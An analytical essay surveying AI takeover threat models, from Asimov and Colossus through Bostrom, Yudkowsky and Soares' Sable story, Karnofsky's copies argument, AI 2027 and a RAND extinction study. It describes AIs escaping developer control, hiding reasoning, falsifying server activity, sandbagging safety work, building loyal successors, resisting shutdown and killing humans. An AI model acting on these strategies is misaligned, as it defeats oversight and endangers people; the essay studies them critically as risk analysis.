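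In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four enormous computers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052, one for each region. They have ended unemployment, famine and war. People follow their advice voluntarily because it is the best available. Ching Hso-lin, who is responsible for the economy of half the world's population, calls his job largely a sinecure.

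In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", small things have started to go wrong in a world economy run by Machines. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, and a food plant at Tientsin is laying off workers. When the staff of Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, ask a Machine about the steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Byerley asks the manufacturer's research director to check the Machines and learns that no human can. Mathematicians spent years designing a brain that could help design a more complicated one, which helped design the next, and the Machines are the product of ten such steps.

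Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, persuades him that the Machines are causing the errors deliberately. The people harmed by these errors, such as the engineer on the canal, belong to the Society. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they are easing their opponents out of important posts with as little harm to each as possible. Managers can still legally disobey the Machines, but the Machines expect some to do so and adjust their instructions to allow for it. Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, and Calvin answers that it never had one.

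Calvin finds this wonderful. She trusts the Machines because engineers built the First Law into them, but the engineers can no longer follow the design, so nobody in the story can test whether the Machines still serve humanity. A Machine that had drifted towards some other aim might also remove its critics and decline to explain. Even obeying the First Law might not make the Machines safe, since Williamson's humanoids also follow their directive faithfully.

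### Colossus and the sealed mountain

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a machine rules by open threats. The 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* follows the same outline.

1. The American president gives a computer named Colossus sole control of the country's nuclear missiles. It will judge threats faster than people can and without panic or anger. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences, so that no enemy can disable it and no frightened official can interfere.
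2. Colossus announces that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian, and Colossus demands a link to it. The two begin with simple arithmetic and within hours reach mathematics that no human can follow.
3. The two governments, alarmed at what the machines may be telling each other, cut the link. Each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The governments give way, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other destroys a Soviet oil complex.
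4. The merged machines start to give orders. They have Guardian's chief designer killed because he knows too much, and put Forbin under constant surveillance. When technicians secretly disarm missiles during routine maintenance, Colossus detonates two warheads in their silos. It then tells the world that it will abolish war, famine and disease, and that people will come to love it.

Colossus is built to prevent war and concludes, without hating anyone, that ruling everyone is the surest way to do so. The president loses the power to refuse it when Forbin seals the computer inside a mountain, though nobody notices until later. Forbin seals it deliberately, because a deterrent that an enemy can switch off deters less. The protection that makes Colossus useful against the Soviet Union also prevents its own government from shutting it down.

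After that, each act of obedience is rational. Suppose the machine demands one man's life and threatens a city of a million people. Counting only lives, obeying is better if the chance that the machine will fire is more than one in a million, and nobody could put the chance that low once it has already fired missiles. This calculation leaves out the fact that obeying makes another demand more likely, but a government that took this into account would still be unable to reach the machine inside the mountain.

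Colossus is brilliant, but it needs little of that intelligence to rule. Its new mathematics plays no part, and a much less intelligent machine with the same missiles in the same mountain could have made the same threats. Intelligence helps it find Guardian and catch the technicians, though to catch them it also relies heavily on cameras and microphones that people install on its orders. It needs people for other work too, such as servicing its missiles and building a larger successor. This puts it in Bales's Goldilocks zone, where an AI can rule people but still needs them.

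### Authority that nobody can take back

Butler, Forster, Williamson, Asimov and Jones treat three conditions as necessary: people depend on the machine, they give it authority, and they have no way to take that authority back. The third condition matters most. Forster's characters can't breathe without the Machine, and Asimov's would risk a return to shortages and war, but Jones's don't need their missile computer to survive. Jones replaces most of the dependence with threats, which also make withdrawing worse than submitting. Butler's Erewhonians did give up their machines, and may have lost half their people in doing so.

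The later stories also depend on there being only one machine to turn to, a condition their authors rarely discuss. A single brain controls all the humanoids, the four Machines use one another's decisions as data, and Colossus merges with its only rival. If Underhill's bank could have hired equally good robots from a competitor, the Institute would have had less power over him. People who can change suppliers may depend on machines in general without being at the mercy of any one of them.

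Unlike the war stories, these stories give the machines no reason to exterminate anyone. Butler's machines need people to tend them, Colossus needs human labour, and the humanoids and the Machines exist to keep people safe. Kuno comes closest to supplying a reason when he says of Forster's Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die", but even he predicts neglect rather than attack.

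## The view that superior intelligence is enough

Colossus rules because a president gave it missiles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine could take over without being given weapons if it were far enough ahead of people in intelligence and had a goal that a takeover would serve. They think it could start as a program with no weapons, money or body, and get all of them by thinking better than people do. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Soares is its president.

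### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) notes that gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on themselves because people have somewhat better brains. He infers that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine far more intelligent than people. He suggests thinking of the gap in intelligence as closer to that between an average person and a beetle than to that between a genius and an average person.

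A score on an intelligence test would not reveal what such a machine could do. If somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, Bostrom writes, nobody would know what followed from it. He therefore lists six tasks that matter for gaining power, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them:

- Intelligence amplification: improving its own intelligence.
- Strategising: planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents.
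- Social manipulation: persuading people and organisations to help it.
- Hacking: breaking into computers to steal money or take over machines.
- Technology research: inventing weapons, surveillance systems and other tools.
- Economic productivity: earning money to buy influence and hardware.

The standard for "good enough" is high. A system has the technology research superpower, for example, only if it is substantially better at such research than the rest of the world combined. At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at any time. Hardly anyone would deny that a system with all six superpowers could take over, but people disagree about whether any system would ever get one.

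Bostrom argues that a system with one superpower could often acquire the rest. An AI that is excellent at improving AI but bad at understanding people could redesign itself to understand them. An AI that is good only at strategy could acquire the other superpowers more slowly, by arranging for human programmers to concentrate their efforts on it. He is less sure about an AI that is good only at engineering. It might need to understand its users, foresee malfunctions and obtain materials before it could surpass human engineers, and by then it would no longer be narrow.

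### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

How quickly an AI could improve itself depends on how hard each improvement is. Bostrom expresses this as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is the difficulty of improving it further. In one of his examples, human researchers supply a constant effort c, and improvement gets easier as the system gets better, so that R = 1/I. The system then doubles in capability every 18 months. Once it contributes as much effort as the researchers do, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and just before the eighteenth month the system is a thousand times more capable than it was at the start.

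Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and other assumptions give different results. If R stays constant and the system does all the work itself, its intelligence grows exponentially, without the sudden leap. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear, because each gain in ability is offset by the added difficulty. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody knows much about how R would behave in the relevant range, though he thinks a fast or medium-speed rise in intelligence is more likely than a slow one.

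The speed at which an AI improves matters because it determines whether the leader has rivals. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He finds that in six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the second country was between one month and five years behind the first. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, it would probably finish before any competitor had started, but if this took decades, several projects would advance at the same time.

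Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if the rise happens at a medium speed. Suppose it takes a year, with nine months of slow progress followed by three of very fast progress, and one project starts six months ahead of the next. The leader finishes in month 12, and the follower's fast progress begins only in month 15, so the leader has three months to disable the follower.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might behave differently. A single AI has no fellow plotters who might later push it out, a risk that people plotting to seize power must consider. An AI with certain goals might also take a gamble that states usually refuse, such as staking all their territory on a 10 per cent chance of becoming ten times larger. And if its technology were good enough, an AI could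 conquer the world with very little effort or loss.

Many people who expect a decisive strategic advantage think a government or company would hold it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with the extinction doctrine, which predicts that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. People who hold either doctrine agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become. So someone can accept most of what Bostrom says about power without expecting the AI itself to take over.

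### Starting with a text channel

Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases. First, programmers build an AI that can improve itself. Second, the AI becomes better at this work than the programmers are. Third, it secretly gathers money, computers and helpers, perhaps while pretending to be docile. Fourth, it acts openly, but only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom adds that the AI will not choose a plan so stupid that people today can see why it would fail, which rules out many of the wars in films.

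On this view, a superintelligent AI would need little access to the outside world. Bostrom writes, "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." He thinks an ordinary screen would be enough, because the AI could use it to direct one cooperative person to buy, carry and connect things.

Yudkowsky makes the same claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that a sufficiently powerful mind with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would not find it difficult to become overwhelmingly capable without relying on human infrastructure. In his usual example, molecular manufacturing, the AI works out how to build microscopic machines and gets somebody who doesn't know whom they are working for to do the first laboratory work. Those machines then build better ones. Bostrom discusses an earlier version of this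 example and points out that only the design work needs superhuman ability; fraudsters already find gullible strangers on the internet every day.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested part of this claim. He played an AI that could communicate only by text and tried to persuade another player to let it out. The other players were sure they would keep it locked up. The first two let him out, but he won only one of three later games, which were played for higher stakes. He never published the conversations. The games suggest that some confident people will change their minds after a conversation, but the players risked losing only a bet.

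Escape has since become less important because companies have connected their systems to the internet and given them tools. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have to persuade a guard to let them out. This makes it easier to believe that an AI could find its first helper or a computer of its own. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could get from there to factories that work without people, which is the more demanding part of Yudkowsky's claim.

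### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

People often ask how an AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one can know who will win without knowing how. An amateur who plays Stockfish, a leading chess program, can be nearly certain of losing but cannot say which moves will beat them, because anyone who could predict the program's moves could play just as well.

The rating system used in chess shows how confident such a prediction can be. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

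1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo formula for chess, a lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula does not include openings or tactics.

But the formula assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. A stronger player who has only a king cannot win, and a beginner with a king and queen can checkmate them after learning one simple technique. An AI that begins as a program on somebody else's computer starts with far less than humanity has. How much skill helps also depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw with a perfect player because the game is too simple for greater skill to help.

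Yudkowsky and Soares think the more intelligent side has an even greater advantage in the real world than in chess, because people don't know all of the world's rules. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they imagine an Aztec soldier watching Spanish ships arrive. He might expect unfamiliar weapons, but he would hardly guess that the strangers could point a stick at somebody and kill him from a distance. An AI that understood physics and human psychology better than people do could likewise win by a method that nobody had thought to guard against.

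The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs shows that people can lose to something they could not have imagined, but the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had centuries of accumulated technology, diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity, and tens of thousands of local allies. Intelligence might produce equivalents of the technology and the allies, but the chess comparison cannot establish that. The comparison supports predicting a winner once there is evidence that one side is much stronger at the game in question. Thousands of games provide that evidence for chess programs, but there is no comparable record for taking over the world.

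### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long fictional scenario about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares limit Sable to methods that readers can follow, and they expect a real superintelligence to find better ones. They do not offer the scenario as a prediction.

The story starts when Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable realises that it would get more of what it wants if it escaped the company's control, and finds a way to keep this aim through further training. Sable can plan this because it is intelligent, but it also depends on hardware that Galvanic supplies and on staff who miss the plan because much of its reasoning is in a form they cannot read.

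Galvanic then sells Sable to businesses, so the company itself spreads the copies. The copies cooperate to get a version of Sable running on computers that Galvanic does not monitor. This takes hacking skill, but also money, which Sable steals or earns, and a market where anyone can rent computers without much explanation.

Human helpers do most of the work in the next part. Sable recruits them with pay, friendship or blackmail, and only some know that they work for an AI. It gains influence over laboratories and other AI companies, partly to stop a rival AI from appearing. Its advantage over a human criminal organisation lies more in having thousands of copies that can run schemes at once without betraying one another than in the brilliance of any single scheme.

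Sable then uses its helpers to cause a pandemic with lasting effects, and people turn to AI for treatments. Governments give it more computers, and robots replace workers who are ill or dead. Sable's knowledge of biology matters a great deal here, but so does people's willingness to give it what it needs, much as Underhill's neighbours do in Williamson's story.

Sable becomes superintelligent only in the last part. It had waited because it did not know how to make itself much smarter without changing its goals. Once it solves that problem, it invents microscopic factories and uses the Earth for its own purposes, and the remaining people die. Its success at this stage comes almost entirely from its intelligence, but by then it already has the computers, the robots and a population that depends on it.

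For most of the story, then, Sable is a very capable system with many copies and good access, and the people it faces are slow to react. It is not the overwhelming mind that Yudkowsky describes in *AGI Ruin*. The story is closer to Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence. Yudkowsky's own warning about fiction also applies, since the scenario's many details cannot all be likely. The scenario helps readers imagine one way of losing, but it is not evidence that intelligence alone would be enough.

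### What the apes can and cannot show

The comparison with apes seems to offer evidence for this view, because it concerns something that really happened. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees survive largely where humans let them. If a modest difference in brains had such large effects, a much greater difference in intelligence might leave humans in the chimpanzees' position.

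The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his criticism. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have vastly larger brains than mice but do not rule them.

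The timing of human progress is another problem for this view. People 20,000 years ago had brains like ours, but their technology was stone axes, bone tools and fire. By Bostrom's own figures, early humans needed about a million years to increase production enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the modern economy does it in about ninety minutes. Most of that acceleration must have had causes other than better brains, such as larger populations, farming, writing, trade and accumulated knowledge.

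Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that more people meant more ideas, and that intelligence gave humans power mainly by letting them pass knowledge on and add to it. *Superintelligence 8* goes further, suggesting that a specific improvement in storing and communicating information might have mattered more than general intelligence. One reader replies that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. So something about human minds made a large difference early on, even if anything like control of the Earth came much later.

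A machine could start with what people have already written down, so it would not have to wait hundreds of thousands of years. Readers who discussed *AGI Ruin* online drew opposite conclusions from this. One argued that AI would face a humanity that already has language, science and organisations, so its advantage would at first be much smaller than the human advantage over other animals. Another answered that AI systems could cooperate better than people ever have, because they could read one another's code, exchange information very quickly and copy their minds. A third noted that, if so, a group of AI systems could become powerful even if each was less impressive on its own.

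The analogy with humans and apes seems to give only limited support to the view that superior intelligence is enough. The history of humans and apes shows that a species that learns and cooperates better can come to dominate others, but not that one brilliant individual could. A single modern human left among chimpanzees, without tools or other people, would be in serious danger from them.

### What the view needs

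*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of the argument, includes the premise that an early superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to take control of any resource on Earth. The physical means still need to be explained. Intelligence alone can provide them only if three things are true.

For superior intelligence to be enough, an AI must gain a great deal from being more intelligent than the best people, in persuasion, strategy and engineering as well as in mathematics. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human ability is no natural ceiling. He cites AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed human players within days. This shows that machines can go far beyond people at Go, but not that they can do the same at influencing a parliament, where some researchers expect sharply diminishing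 returns to intelligence.

**Few bottlenecks in experiment and manufacture.** AlphaZero could play millions of games inside a computer, at almost no cost and with a clear result each time. A new material or machine has to be tested in the physical world. If a project takes nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need a year to finish it, so the project would go only ten times faster.

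Yudkowsky answers that a better mind needs fewer experiments because it learns more from each. He thinks people learn far less from a given amount of evidence than is possible. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, offers some support for both sides. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years. Bostrom's example of molecular manufacturing requires an AI to solve this problem. But AlphaFold had learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over about fifty years. Its success shows that computation can replace many experiments once people have done enough of them to learn from, but not that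 an AI could skip experiments in fields where nobody has collected the data. An AI would also need somebody or something to build what it designed, even if the design were perfect.

Bostrom measures an AI's superpowers against everyone else's abilities, so an AI can lose one if its competitors catch up, even if its own abilities don't decline. Several AI systems of similar strength might watch one another, and people might use some of them for defence. The view therefore depends on one system, or a group that acts as one, getting far ahead before others can respond.

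Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in her 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in AI ability that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly defend. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint. If progress is gradual, people can study weaker systems, learn from their failures and use them to help control stronger ones.

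Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument does not depend on AI improving suddenly. He said that however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, and people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in the book by comparing AI to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

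Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the danger of a first fatal mistake, but that point is about safety engineering and does not settle whether one system could defeat its rivals. On Bostrom's analysis, a slow rise makes it likely that several projects will reach high levels of capability at about the same time, in which case no single system could count on its intelligence to defeat the rest. A system would have to merge with its rivals, bargain with them or stop them early, as Sable does when it interferes with other AI companies.

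## The view that numbers and access are enough

For most of its story, Sable relies on thousands of copies of itself and on the computers that people let it use. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that copies and computers could be enough by themselves. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he sets Bostrom's superpowers aside and assumes AI systems are only as capable as humans. He thinks they could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together.

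By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his claim is about takeover, and extinction is one form it might take. He leaves the systems' motive to other posts. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then to consider whether the attempt would succeed. This is a large assumption, because it gives the systems a common aim and the ability to act on it together.

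### How many copies the computers could run

Training an AI takes an enormous amount of computation, but running one copy afterwards takes comparatively little. The computing power that produced the first human-level AI could therefore run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky estimates the number with figures from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which works out how much computation human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. He uses two inputs:

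- Training takes 10^30 FLOP. This is ten times the report's central estimate of what a developer could use in 2036, and near the 30th percentile of one of its estimates of what training would require.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of the report's central estimate.

Dividing the first by the second gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year each. The copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

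Training runs in 2026 are still far smaller than Karnofsky's. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected a leading company to reach 10^27 by late 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had yet used much more training compute than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025, required. Even 10^27 is only a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. By his estimate of the compute each copy needs, that would run about 300,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one very large company.

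Running a copy, however, may take less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word or part of a word that it writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and writes ten words a second would need about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a fiftieth of Karnofsky's figure. The same 10^27 FLOP would then run about 16 million copies for a year. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether a human-level system could run on so little computing power. The estimate is uncertain because a tenfold change in either input changes the number of copies tenfold.

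Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and notes that a later date would make its starting population larger. By the same reasoning, people who expect human-level AI within a few years should expect a smaller starting population.

Readers who discussed the Cold Takes post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked who would pay for all these copies, since a company that had spent 99 per cent of its budget on training could not then afford to run 300 million of them. One reply was that a successful system would soon attract at least as much money again, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. That seems right about the money, but it would mostly go to renting chips that already exist, and factories can make new ones only at a limited rate.

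This also limits the next step in the argument. Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as a starting point. They could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions. The United States has slightly more than 300 million people and an army, and it has not conquered the world, so the argument needs some growth of this kind.

### Skilled people on another planet

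To argue that programs could be dangerous, Karnofsky imagines another planet with a growing population of highly skilled people, comparable in number to humanity, who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about them, and so should also worry about a large population of AI systems without bodies.

The comparison shows how much someone can do from a distance, such as stealing, trading, blackmailing and hiring. But people on Earth could not switch off the other planet, whereas AI systems run in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. In another way, the comparison understates the danger, because few companies would give hostile strangers their server passwords, but many give them to AI systems.

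Karnofsky argues that, to avoid being shut down, the AI systems would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might recruit people with money, lies, threats or honest promises of good treatment later, and have those people rent the property in their own names. They might falsify what a company sees on its servers, so that the AI copies running there appear to be working hard for it. If they already operated military drones, they could defend territory or make a deal with a government. A headquarters with enough weapons and allies might be as safe from attack as many small countries are today.

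Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could live in a small space, perhaps underground, but this looks difficult with current hardware. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of data centres that has the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and draws two gigawatts. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, enough to run ten copies by Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each needs. Three hundred million copies would need 30 million such chips and about 24 gigawatts, the output of two dozen large nuclear reactors. A million copies would need about 80 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary data centre. Better chips would lower both numbers, but for now a secret headquarters could hold only the equivalent of a large organisation, not a population that could rival humanity. Most of the copies would have to run in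 the open, on computers that people believed they controlled.

Karnofsky expects much the same. In his main scenario, people make the copies themselves because the copies are profitable, and the copies behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. He also considers a world that keeps human-level AI scarce, and thinks it might be even more dangerous. Borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, he describes that world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single escaped AI could rent or break into idle computers and multiply with little competition. The AI would have to build up its numbers itself, and its success would depend on whether anyone noticed.

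### Rival owners and warning signs

Karnofsky argues that companies and governments with AI can't be relied on to check one another if the AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because then only the total strength of each side matters. He accepts that pointing to such checks is a reasonable reply to many horror stories about military technology.

This is his weakest answer, because whether AI systems would coordinate is the point in dispute. One forum reader suggested that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might break up their cooperation, and that competition among them could give people time to react. A reply, apparently from Karnofsky, rated the chance "at least reasonably high" that AI systems produced by similar methods would share many goals or find it easier to work with each other than with people. Similar training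 might well produce similar aims, but similar aims can still conflict, as when two systems each want all the world's computers for themselves.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. Isolated AI systems that misbehaved too early would cause scattered incidents, and the world would go on using AI.

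The comparison with revolutions applies to both sides. The same reader pointed out that people might also start fighting quickly, and that they would have more reason to unite than in a civil war because a takeover would be bad for nearly everyone. But the reader added that humanity has a mixed record of uniting against global problems. Unlike a government facing a revolution, AI companies can partly read the minds of their AIs and restore them to an earlier state for questioning, as long as the companies still control the machines.

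### *AI 2027*

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. *AI 2027* is the best-known attempt at one. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, and everyone dies in the one the team wrote first.

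In early 2026 a system called Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's work on better algorithms by 50%. By March 2027 Agent-3 has taken over the coding, and by June most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add. Agent-3 also starts advising the company on dividing its resources and dealing with the government. By September its successor, Agent-4, has significant control over the company's daily operations and is in charge of its cybersecurity.

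Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it secretly works against the company. Researchers find evidence of this. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it does better at some safety work, as if it had been making an effort to do that work badly. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo about the evidence to the press, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. But the evidence is not conclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4.

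Agent-5 next gains the government's trust. By the end of 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly, and most do so for hours every day. It could try a coup then, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits and makes itself indispensable.

In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both militaries let AI make decisions that people used to make. Both countries also set up special zones where AI plans the factories and instructs human builders through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

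The American and Chinese systems have different goals, but in 2029 they arrange a peace treaty under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AI systems, though the governments believe it will serve both nations. It keeps people rich and healthy while its factories spread. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of further expansion, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

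*AI 2027* supports Karnofsky on access more than on numbers. In the AI Futures Project's web version, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027 at thirty times human speed, but they make its algorithms improve only four times faster, because experiments and judgement remain bottlenecks. In September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at fifty times human speed, and progress is about fifty times faster. The number of copies multiplied by their speed has grown two and a half times, but their effect has grown more than twelve times, mostly because Agent-4 is better at research than any human. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field, so the later chapters cannot show what a human-level population could do.

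### How the scenario compares with events

Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's writers, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible while still making specific claims. When the story came out, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for AI that could do what people do, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

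In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they found that most of their descriptions of the year had held up. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but AI was speeding up AI research less than they had expected. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, the estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

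Their forecasts have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers. Later that year, the project reported another slight shift in the same direction.

These results are evidence about how fast AI is improving. They test predictions from the opening chapters, before any AI in the story has turned against people, so a good score is little evidence of whether officials would hand over the army. One finding is relevant to the takeover itself. The team had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but judged the real lead to be zero to two months. A closer race makes it harder for one system to get far ahead, but it also strengthens the argument that wins the committee's vote.

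Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells a faster and more violent story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). His AI escapes its developer's control, provokes a war between the United States and China, and uses biological weapons during the war. Most people die, but the AI keeps a few alive. Clymer's AI attacks while its industry is still small, whereas Consensus-1 waits until it owns the factories and nobody could resist. Clymer's AI needs far less permission from people, but it takes a much greater risk and has to build most of its economy after the war.

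### Copies that agree and people who keep agreeing

Large numbers of AI copies can substitute for superior intelligence only if the copies share a goal. Having the same weights doesn't guarantee this, because each copy may aim only to complete its own task. A million such copies would have no more of a shared goal than a million employees who each want a bonus. In *AI 2027*, a single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, and only the collective tries to preserve itself, as organisations do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked as a group, but towards a much narrower goal than ruling the world.

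The copies also have to communicate without people understanding them. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. Half a million copies then have to send one another messages in English, which older models can read. The researchers question earlier versions of Agent-4 separately, and these versions contradict one another because they cannot agree on a story. In this scenario, having more copies helps the humans, because each copy is another one they can question.

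Wide deployment matters because it puts the copies where they can act. Even a very large population confined to a few data centres could lose to whoever controls the power supply. But an AI can gain power before it is widely deployed. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 to the public, and Agent-4 gains its power from its position inside the company. Its successors, however, cannot use force until AI runs factories and weapons in many places.

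People in *AI 2027* grant this access one step at a time, each time for a reason such as a close rival, a great deal of money, or months without anything going wrong. The early steps are real choices, but the later ones are less so because Agent-5 by then supplies most of the information people use to decide. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, more than two years before anyone dies. A company that refused alone would, like Underhill, be unable to stop the others.

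## Why some analysts think extinction would be very hard

Even Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, has to send drones after survivors. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND analysts Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon investigated whether any AI could kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all, whatever tools it had.

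Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and counted an attempt as a failure if any human survived. They worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats commonly regarded as existential. Vermeer says forecasts of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 often fall between 0 and 10 per cent, but he doubts that they help governments reduce the risk.

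The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Whenever the analysts cannot tell whether a method would work, the hypothesis remains unrefuted, so a failure to refute it would not prove that people are safe.

### Bombs, disease and heat

Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer thinks even if an AI fired them all, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter, in which smoke would block sunlight and cool the Earth. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

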